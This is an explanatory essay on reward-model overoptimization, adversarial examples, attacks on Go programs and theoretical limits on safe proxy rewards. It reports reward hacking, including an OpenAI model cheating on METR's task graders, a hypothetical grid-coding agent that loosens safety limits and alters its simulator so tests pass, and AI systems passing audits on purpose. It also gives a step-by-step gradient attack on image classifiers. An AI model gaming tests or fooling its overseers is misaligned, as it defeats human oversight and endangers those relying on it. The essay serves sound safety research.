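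On either curve, returns to data diminish steeply. The theoretical ceiling scales with the square root of log *M*. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log *M* only from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times more data raises the ceiling by about 40%. Doubling the ceiling means quadrupling log *M*, which takes the fourth power of the dataset size, or about 130 billion comparisons when starting from 600. The amount of optimization worth applying also grows slowly, and Aouad and colleagues suggest setting the KL budget in proportion to log *pM*.

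Aouad and colleagues found each peak from the gold scores. Developers who have only the proxy would see its score still rising as they passed the peak, so they couldn't tell from it when to stop.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimization* uses no separate reward model. It trains a language model to make the preferred answers in a dataset more probable, relative to the starting model, than the rejected ones. Because there is no separate scorer to exploit and the model never trains on its own new outputs, one might expect overoptimization to disappear.

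Learned rewards don't stay accurate under strong optimization, according to Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three direct alignment methods and seven strengths of KL constraint. As a proxy for true quality, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With loose constraints, most models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest held up better and hardly declined with one of the three methods.

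Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a parabola in KL divergence. A parabola in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so these win rates are not enough to choose between the two formulas.

These methods implicitly score each answer by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues checked how often this implicit score ranked preferred answers above rejected ones. For two of the three methods, that accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. The third showed a weak relation, but only because larger models were better at both. A developer who picked the model with the most accurate implicit score would therefore not reliably get the best summaries.

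Correcting for a known bias towards length didn't solve the problem either. Human preference data tends to favour longer answers, and these methods exaggerate that tendency. The correction changed the shape of the curve, but the models still overoptimized, perhaps more than before.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

In the million-plan example, a second scorer with independent mistakes would have removed nearly all the bad plans. An *ensemble* applies the same idea by training several reward models and combining their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three common ways to combine them: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty that grows with disagreement. The last two are *pessimistic* because they mark down answers that the models disagree about. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*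 (2025), the reason to use the lowest score is that the optimizer cannot exploit an answer unless every model overrates it.

An ensemble of reward models fails when every member overrates the same answer. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the benefit of an ensemble. If the errors of *J* models have an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is equivalent to *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent models. In several ensembles they measured, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8.

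Ensembling delays over-optimization. For errors with light tails, Afrin and Shihab prove that the score of the best of *K* answers overstates its quality by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, apart from any fixed offset for the prompt, where *v* measures the spread of the ensemble's errors. An ensemble equivalent to 1.5 independent models cuts *v* by a third. Raising log *K* by half, for example by comparing about 32,000 answers instead of 1,000, returns the bound to its original value.

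The figure of 1.5 may understate the benefit of ensembles because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model. Any noise in that model looks the same as a mistake shared by all the ensemble's members.

Disagreement among reward models can't reveal mistakes they all share. If every model overrates confident-sounding answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if those answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so someone has to check the answers by other means.

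Another test used school-level maths problems with known answers, so checking was easy. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and up to five reward models chose among them. Only about 37% of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the 32. The average of all five reward models picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than the average single model. The lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty each reached 10.8%, statistically indistinguishable from the plain average. Ensembling also reduced how much the winning score overstated the answer's quality. The gain is real but small compared with the 37% that a perfect scorer would reach, and the test covered only one kind of task and one weak language model.

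Earlier experiments had similar results. In a 2023 paper cited by Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which means exploiting flaws in a reward. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before training on preferences, but all members shared some mistakes, and optimization still exploited them.

### Training on the mistakes

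Another remedy is to search for a reward model's mistakes and train on them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. Such answers are probably bad, so the researchers could add them to the training data as rejected answers, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as preferred, without paying for human labels.

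The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human judges reviewed about 50 cases per model and agreed that it had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of cases for a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. The 27-billion model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to text without punctuation.

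Ordinary optimization found far fewer such failures. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against each reward model for three times as long as was useful, judges confirmed a mistake in only 18% to 24% of cases. Many of the resulting answers were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. So a policy trained to maximize a reward model's score, at least one with 8 billion parameters, can miss glaring mistakes in the reward model that an attacker searching for them finds almost every time.

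After two rounds of attack and retraining, with about 1,000 adversarial pairs per round, the attacks stopped working. In later reinforcement learning, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Peak performance rose only slightly, and the procedure took three times the computing time, 672 GPU-hours against 224. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs are too similar to one another.

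Ordinary accuracy barely changed, going from 83.3 to 84.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Two reward models can therefore score almost the same on typical cases while one is fooled by nearly every attack and the other resists them. This is good evidence that robustness is separate from typical accuracy, although the resistance is only to attacks of this one design. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker relying on disagreement between two reward models will miss any answer that fools both.

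The same experiments help explain why penalizing disagreement between reward models achieves so little. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among adversarial answers. The penalty therefore adds mostly noise until the optimizer reaches strange outputs. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes building caution into the reward model itself, by training it to give low scores to the policy's current outputs while the policy trains to score highly.

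### Where the experiments fall short

The gold model is also a learned model, so these experiments measure how a proxy departs from the gold model but miss any way the gold model departs from human judgment. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would copy its mistakes too. In the riddle, for example, the gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48. In some of their experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used as the gold model the same 70-billion-parameter model that attackers fooled 83% of the time. Aouad and colleagues' gold model is a later version from the same family.

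Independent references don't settle the question either, because they can disagree. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different families as stand-ins for true quality. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to favour opposite answers. The estimated harm from optimizing against an ensemble therefore depended on which judge the researchers trusted.

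Aouad and colleagues assume normally distributed true values, but the gold scores they examined for four prompts had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The √log *M* curve still fitted, which suggests that the rule doesn't depend on the exact shape of the distribution. They have not yet extended the theory to other distributions.

Aouad and colleagues only selected among samples and did not train a policy against their proxies. Afrin and Shihab did the same, apart from a small, inconclusive pilot that trained policies. Selecting the best of 8,192 answers produces a KL divergence of about 8 from the starting model, and it can only return answers that model already writes occasionally. Training can move a policy to answers the starting model would almost never produce, which is how Bukharin and colleagues' attacker found its gibberish. The sampling results are therefore weak evidence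 about the strongest optimization. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences among the tests still to be done.

### Cheating on task graders

AI agents that carry out long tasks now show a related problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depending on whether it counted the runs in which the model had cheated as successes, counted them as failures or left them out. It did not consider any of the three robust.

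Wang and colleagues class behaviour of this sort, such as rewriting the tests that check a program, as exploiting the environment rather than a learned evaluator's blind spots. METR's example shows that capable agents exploit flawed checks in practice, but because it involves task graders, it can't show how well a learned concept of a good outcome would hold up against the same agents.

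## Why do chosen inputs fool models that know the category?

Learned concepts are easier to test in image classifiers than in reward models, because anyone can look at a photograph and check whether it shows a cat. On standard sets of photographs, the best classifiers are right nearly every time. But researchers have known for more than a decade how to alter such photographs so slightly that people notice nothing, while an ordinary classifier assigns them to a different category. These altered pictures are called *adversarial examples*, and they are the best-studied kind of adversarial input.

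### Following the gradient

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories such as cats and trucks, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier turns these into a probability for each category. The *gradient* of a probability is how much it would change if each number rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the network while the images stay fixed. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, an attacker can instead adjust the image while the network stays fixed. The usual procedure has five steps:

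1. Take a photograph of a cat and add a little random noise.
2. Calculate how the probability of "cat" responds to each of the 3,072 numbers.
3. Move every number by 2/255 in whichever direction lowers that probability.
4. If any number is now more than 8/255 (about 3% of the full range) from its original value, move it back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 10 to 40 times.

Such small changes are enough because they all move the score in the same direction. Suppose the score for "cat" is equally sensitive to each of the 3,072 numbers in the image. Changing them all in the harmful direction changes the score 3,072 times as much as changing one. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so together they typically change the score only about 55 times as much as one does (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). The chosen changes are therefore about 55 times as effective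 as random noise. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the factor is about 388.

Ordinary test error measures how often a classifier fails on typical cases, the photographs that someone happened to collect. An adversarial example is found by deliberately searching for failures near a photograph, and it can exist even if the classifier made no test errors. Researchers therefore also report *robust accuracy*, the share of test photographs for which a set of strong attacks finds no misclassification within the 8/255 limit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this figure can overstate a network's robustness but not understate it, because a stronger attack might succeed where the known ones fail.

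### Errors close to every typical point

One explanation of adversarial examples is geometric. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) devised a task in which the right answer is known for every input. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions that share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a gradient search that stayed on the spheres still found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

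This happens because nearly all the surface of a sphere in 500 dimensions lies close to its equator, wherever you place the poles. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the surface must extend to within about 0.10 of the equator, so even then a typical point is only about 0.10 from an error.

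Gilmer and colleagues prove that on this task, no classifier's average distance to the nearest error can exceed about *z*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions and *z* is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of one in a million, the limit is 0.21. That is only about twice the limit at an error rate of one in a hundred, even though the classifier makes 1/10,000 as many errors.

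The result does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. They used a simpler network whose boundary between the spheres is always an ellipsoid, and it learned a perfect boundary when given an unlimited supply of new points. When trained on only a million points, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that set the shape of its boundary were wrong. The errors in these coefficients cancelled out on a typical point, and a search could find the points where they didn't.

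In another run, the network started at a perfect solution and continued training. Its average loss on test points improved, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Ordinary training can therefore spoil a concept that is already right everywhere, because it optimizes average performance.

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the theorem applies to them only to a limited extent. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist when the examples of each category are concentrated in a small region. High dimension alone therefore does not make adversarial examples inevitable.

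Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network's vulnerability to chosen inputs depends on the dimension of the region it assigns to each category. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident that the image belonged to a given category, such as "cat". They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. Natural photographs of one CIFAR-10 category vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions, depending on the measure. The images that an ordinary network confidently put in one category varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Because each category's region extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture is close to it.

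CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions, had the same problem. The region of images it matched to a string of gibberish had about as many dimensions as the region it matched to "a photo of a bedroom", and sample images from both looked like noise.

Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions. Even the most robust averaged about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs by the same measure. In one of these networks, the regions for horse, dog and deer had only 140, 133 and 80 dimensions, and some random samples from them were recognisable as the right animal. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that shrinking the region would make a network robust. The sampling started from noise and stopped at the first image that passed, so some of the measured variety may come from the starting points.

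### Signals that people do not use

A network may also rely on patterns that predict the category but that people don't notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *robust* if that correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make to each image. A useful feature that isn't robust helps the network classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

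To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to another category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the training set looks completely mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat", for example. But a new network trained only on these images classified unaltered photographs well. The invisible alterations must therefore contain real information about what cats look like.

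In the reverse experiment, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier.

This explanation also accounts for why an image that fools one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data will find the same hidden signals. A classifier can therefore be vulnerable without having learned anything false. Training rewards the use of any signal that predicts the labels, and the labels don't show which signals people would count as part of being a cat.

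Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these *adversarial bugs*, blind spots of one trained network that don't depend on useful features in the data. Salvatore and colleagues add that hidden signals alone would not explain why the whole region for a category shrinks in robust networks.

### Crowded internal representations

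Recent work has looked for a cause inside the network. A network represents features as directions in the space of its internal activations, and it often represents more features than that space has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is normally small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. Suppose the "truck" direction overlaps with 100 other features by 0.05 each. An ordinary image that fully activates three of them adds at most 0.15 to "truck", but an attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of only 0.2 adds 1.0.

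Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that passed their inputs through a narrow layer and then had to pick the category with the most evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were categories, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and they closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps. The share of attacks on one network that also fooled another rose from 5% to 98% as the training data pushed the networks towards the same internal arrangement.

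In image classifiers, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the scores of other categories. The correlation was 0.89 when the ten categories of CIFAR-10 had two dimensions. It was only 0.16 with ten dimensions, but attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that crowding is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suspect that the main cause is superposition, the crowding of many features into a network of limited size. In toy networks, more crowding made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced crowding. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only whether training against attacks reduced crowding, which they measured indirectly by how well another network could separate the activations into individual features. Attacked images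 activated up to 2.8 times as many of these features as the originals. If Gorton and Lewis are right, robustness involves an unavoidable tradeoff, because crowding is how a network of limited size handles so many features.

Researchers have not agreed on a single cause, and several may act at once. Depending on the explanation, making a network robust mainly requires fewer errors, training that rules out the hidden signals, or more room for its features.

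### How far adversarial training and scale go

*Adversarial training* is the standard defence. At each training step, developers use the network's own gradients to attack the training images, then train the network to classify the attacked images correctly. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation. The same idea has had some success with reward models, though only against one design of attack.

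In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether a lack of scale explains the remaining gap. They trained networks of different sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to guide the training of a larger network on 500 million images. This network correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and 73.71% of attacked ones. The previous record on attacked photographs was about 71%. Ordinary classifiers get nearly 100% of the unaltered photographs right, so the robust network was still less accurate on those.

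The curves predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors of the time. They conclude that relying on scale alone is impractical and that progress needs better algorithms and architectures. Salvatore and colleagues, who compared networks including one from this study, still described neural networks in March 2026 as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

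Part of the gap comes from flawed test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best network. On average, the three people labelled only about 64% of them correctly. The team judged 727 of the images *invalid*, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original category, such as a photograph of a horse that no longer looked like a horse to people. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong category. When the team removed the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49%, against an estimated 96.46% for people.

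These human figures are rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and the estimate assumes that people would correctly label every image the network got right. The attacks also targeted the network, so the figures don't measure how people would do against attacks designed to fool people.

Even a perfect result on this test would fall far short of what a planner needs. Adversarial training requires the correct label for every attacked image, and it gets this by assuming that a small enough edit won't change the label. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that this assumption doesn't help when the "attacker" is a very capable AI choosing among ways to rearrange the world, because nothing limits the AI to small changes. The designers would need people to judge arbitrary situations, and those judgments are slow to collect and may be wrong.

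### Human and monkey vision

People are not perfectly robust either. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), who adversarially trained image classifiers and then attacked them. The altered photographs changed what people reported seeing when they viewed them for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The attacks could move an image a distance of up to 30, which is small compared with the distance of about 130 between two typical photographs. The changes averaged about 8% of the full range for each colour value, more than in the CIFAR-10 test.

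Neurons in monkeys' brains show a similar effect. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2022), who attacked neurons in the primate visual system and found them about as susceptible as adversarially trained networks. A change in a neuron's response is weaker evidence than a change in what the animal perceives, but the finding still casts doubt on the idea that copying the brain's representations would be enough to make a network robust.

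Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, predicted in 2018 that networks trained by gradient descent would keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power would not remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough data and a large enough network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* tentatively takes the human results as support for Christiano, since the changes that fool a robust network also matter to people. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of the computing power that robustness would require suggests that the squiggles could still be there in practice.

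A concept that matched human judgment exactly would share these weak spots, which matters more where a planner can try to persuade its judges.

### Superhuman Go programs

The rules of Go settle who has won, so a Go program's failure cannot be due to an ambiguous label. Go programs also learn by playing against themselves, so they constantly practice against an opponent. Go is therefore where one would most expect competence to produce robustness.

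*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained adversary programs only to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The adversaries won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and more than 97% when it searched enough to be superhuman. Yet they played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. The adversaries also beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use the same strategy.

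More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move. Any planner that searches with a learned evaluator may have the same weakness, because looking further ahead doesn't reliably correct a wrong evaluation.

KataGo's developer responded by adding adversarial training, and claimed only that the program should now be "partially resistant" to the main attack, which uses groups of stones that form a ring. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) examined three defences: training on hand-made positions that contain the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

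The Go results show that a system can be far better than people on typical cases and still lose almost every game to an opponent that looks for its mistakes. They don't show that people lack such weaknesses, because it would be impractical to search for them by playing millions of games against a human expert.

### When the main system is the adversary

A diamond-making AI may have no enemies looking for pictures or positions that fool it, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that the danger can come from training itself. Most plans for aligning a powerful *main system* use one or more *helper* models, such as a reward model, to train or check it. If training rewards the main system for a high score from the helper, it also rewards anything that fools the helper into giving one. Training therefore searches for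 the helper's mistakes, even if nobody intends an attack.

FAR.AI rates the risk by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. These ratings are subjective.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people supervise other AIs | Medium | High | High |
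| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, amplified by consulting copies | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools used only to audit the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The risk is lower when the main system isn't rewarded based on the helper's scores. If the system only imitates human demonstrations, training doesn't push it to fool the helper. The closest equivalent failure is memorizing the demonstrations too closely, which is fairly harmless. But FAR.AI notes that imitation also limits the system to around human performance.

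In *Iterated distillation and amplification*, a model that has learned by imitation answers harder questions by putting smaller ones to copies of itself, and a new model then learns to imitate the combined answer. Optimization discourages the model from asking questions that would make its copies fail, which steers it away from adversarial inputs. However, the model may have detailed information about its own weaknesses, and a single bad answer could introduce errors into all the answers that depend on it.

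Tools that only evaluate the main system also face less pressure, provided their results stay out of training. In practice some pressure remains, because developers who stop a training run or change its settings whenever an audit looks bad are selecting for systems that pass. A main system that understands its situation and has long-term goals might also try to pass on purpose, although it could not learn how by trial and error.

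The argument is more convincing about incentives than about ability, since ordinary reinforcement learning found far fewer mistakes than Bukharin and colleagues' attacker did. But main systems may get better at finding such mistakes as they grow more capable. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it is solved only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it is never solved. By "solved" it meant only that attackers could not practically cause a catastrophe, so a system that met this standard could still make mistakes that hurt its performance.

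## How much must a score specify to be safe at full strength?

Optimizers can find inputs that reward models, image classifiers and Go programs misjudge. Retraining can remove particular failures, but it doesn't tell designers how much a score must get right before a perfect optimizer could safely maximize it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, a score that a fully capable agent can safely maximize must contain a minimum number of bits of information about what people want. They argue that for realistic tasks this minimum is far more than anyone could supply.

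### A proxy, and an agent that knows the environment

Their model has a designer, an environment and an agent. Each policy the agent could follow leads, perhaps with some randomness, to an *outcome*, such as the complete future record of a power grid. The designer's *true reward* corresponds to the true value and assigns every possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer can't write this reward down in full, so the agent uses a *proxy reward*, which is the score.

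Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives *consequentialist*. Their results don't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating human demonstrations.

The designer chooses the proxy reward first. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, so nothing limits the optimization pressure.

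The *mutual information* between the proxy and the true reward measures how much the proxy specifies. It is the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. A fixed-length message that conveys the designer's preferences, whether as code, preference labels or written principles, must be at least that many bits long.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophe uses two reference levels. The *contemporary value* is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best average true reward from a fully capable agent that maximizes a reward unrelated to those preferences. A superintelligent robot with such a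 reward would rearrange the world to produce whatever camera images an arbitrary function scored highly.

Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where the primordial value is near zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold. The threshold must be at least the primordial value plus half a standard deviation of the reward behind the primordial value, and at most the contemporary value.

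In the earlier calculations on Goodhart's law, heavy-tailed errors brought the winner's true value back to the pool's average. That is a mild failure if the pool consists of a chatbot's ordinary answers. Here the pool is everything a perfect agent could bring about, and most of it is much worse than the current world, so the same result is a far more serious failure.

Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility keeps the value of its current, human-run operations. Random actions would probably do little harm either, because getting a code change accepted takes skill. But suppose a superintelligent agent maximizes a proxy based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters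 the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch either loophole after noticing it. Marklund and colleagues accept that no single failure is inevitable, but argue that too many failures are possible to exclude them all in advance.

### Why the proxy needs back-up outcomes

A simplified case shows where the large numbers come from. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of one, or unsafe, with a true reward of zero. One in a hundred is safe, and knowing about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. The agent can attain only some outcomes, and the designer doesn't know which. Each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable.

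This is equivalent to sorting the outcomes at random into a billion groups and then drawing one group to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy carries no information about the true reward, the chosen outcome is safe 1% of the time.

Suppose the designer wants the outcome to be safe half the time. The proxy then needs information about every group, because any of them might be drawn. Identifying a safe outcome when one in a hundred is safe takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Doing this for half the groups takes an average of 3.3 bits per group across all groups. The minimum is about one bit lower, 2.3 bits per group, because it doesn't matter which half the designer gets right. This minimum is the KL divergence between a 50% chance of safety and a 1% chance. For a billion groups, the proxy therefore needs about 2.3 billion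 bits.

The general theorem has the same form. If the agent's average true reward is at least *V*, the mutual information must be at least

(1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*))].

Here *V* is the safety threshold and *q* is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible, and *p* is the highest attainability of any outcome. The theorem assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes and follow the same distribution. It also assumes that what is attainable is independent of what the designer wants.

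The part in square brackets is the KL term. When *q* is small, it is roughly *V* times the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* is there because the agent may not be able to attain a given safe outcome. On average, it would have to try 1/*p* safe outcomes to find one it could attain, so the designer has to supply a list of about that many.

### Is 290 megabytes too much?

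With a threshold of 0.5, a *q* of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a billion, the theorem gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Attainability has by far the largest effect on the result.

| Attainability | Minimum information | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits | 290 bytes |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes |
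| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |
| One in 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ bits | 290 petabytes |

The other inputs matter much less. Lowering *q* from 0.01 to one in a million raises the KL term from 2.3 bits to 9, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases it from 2.3 bits to 5.5.

Nobody could write 290 megabytes of preferences by hand, and human comparisons couldn't supply them either. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons, nearly 8,000 times as many as in the largest dataset Aouad and colleagues used.

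A model pretrained on human text is in a better position, because 290 megabytes is only about as much plain text as a few hundred books. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds about 1.1 trillion bits, roughly 480 times the minimum. We don't know how many of those bits concern human preferences, so this is only an upper limit. But if the model has learned most of what it needs from text, the designer has to convey only the rest, which might just mean pointing out the right concept. So the theorem doesn't rule out a safe proxy at an attainability of one in a billion, but it does for this model at one in a trillion, because the minimum is then more than the model can store.

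Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list of back-ups might run to millions or billions of outcomes. These much larger figures are illustrations, not estimates. The first seems too high, because the KL term counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to write one out in full. Picking one out takes a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) is safe, which would mean that nearly every detail of the record matters. Most details of a grid's future, such as which customer reports a fault on which day, probably don't matter. If fixing a thousand yes-or-no features is enough to make an outcome safe, the KL term is a few hundred bits.

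### When similar outcomes have similar value

The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes is very strong, because it implies that learning that one future is good reveals nothing about another that differs only in the date of a customer's phone call. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into known *cells*. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, but the rewards of different cells are still independent. The bound keeps its form, but *p* becomes the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in the most attainable cell.

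They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the environment has no randomness and the agent can attain either every outcome in a cell or none of them. The cell is then no more attainable than any single outcome in it, and the bound stays the same.

At the opposite extreme, the outcomes in a cell are attainable independently of one another. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, a cell of a million outcomes has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an attainable one, and the bound falls from 2.3 billion bits to about 2,300. For a cell of a billion outcomes, the chance is 63% and the bound is less than four bits.

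Real cases lie between these extremes, and Marklund and colleagues don't measure where. A category such as "the grid keeps running and nobody is hurt" seems closer to the second extreme, because it covers an enormous number of detailed futures that an agent could reach by many different routes. But a small bound doesn't guarantee safety. The theorem gives only a minimum, and a proxy can carry far more information than that and still give its highest score to a terrible outcome.

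### A concept with a short description

Outcomes can also resemble each other without sharing a cell. The definition of diamond, for example, takes one sentence and determines the true value of every outcome described atom by atom. The mutual information cannot exceed the length of a full description of the true reward. If a million bits were enough to describe what the designer wants, no proxy could need more, however long the list of back-ups. The independence assumption excludes every reward function of this kind, so the theorem does not apply to compressible concepts.

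Whether "good outcome" is compressible in this sense is an open question. It depends partly on whether the world has natural abstractions, meaning categories that very different minds would all arrive at. Marklund and colleagues assume that human preferences are too complex to codify. That may be true, but a complex concept can still have a lot of structure. For example, anyone who has a rule that takes a billion bits to write down can still apply it to outcomes nobody has considered.

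A concept the theorem does not cover may still be unsafe to maximize, since the AI could learn a slightly wrong version of the rule. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this problem with a separate theoretical model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They work out exactly when an alignment technique can let through an agent whose values would lead to catastrophe, which depends both on how accurate the technique is and on what the true values are.

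### A proxy fixed in advance

The theorem also requires the designer to fix the proxy before anyone knows what is attainable. Most of the bits needed in the simplified case come from this requirement. If the designer could wait until the agent had discovered which of the billion groups was attainable, specifying a safe outcome in that group would take about 6.6 bits.

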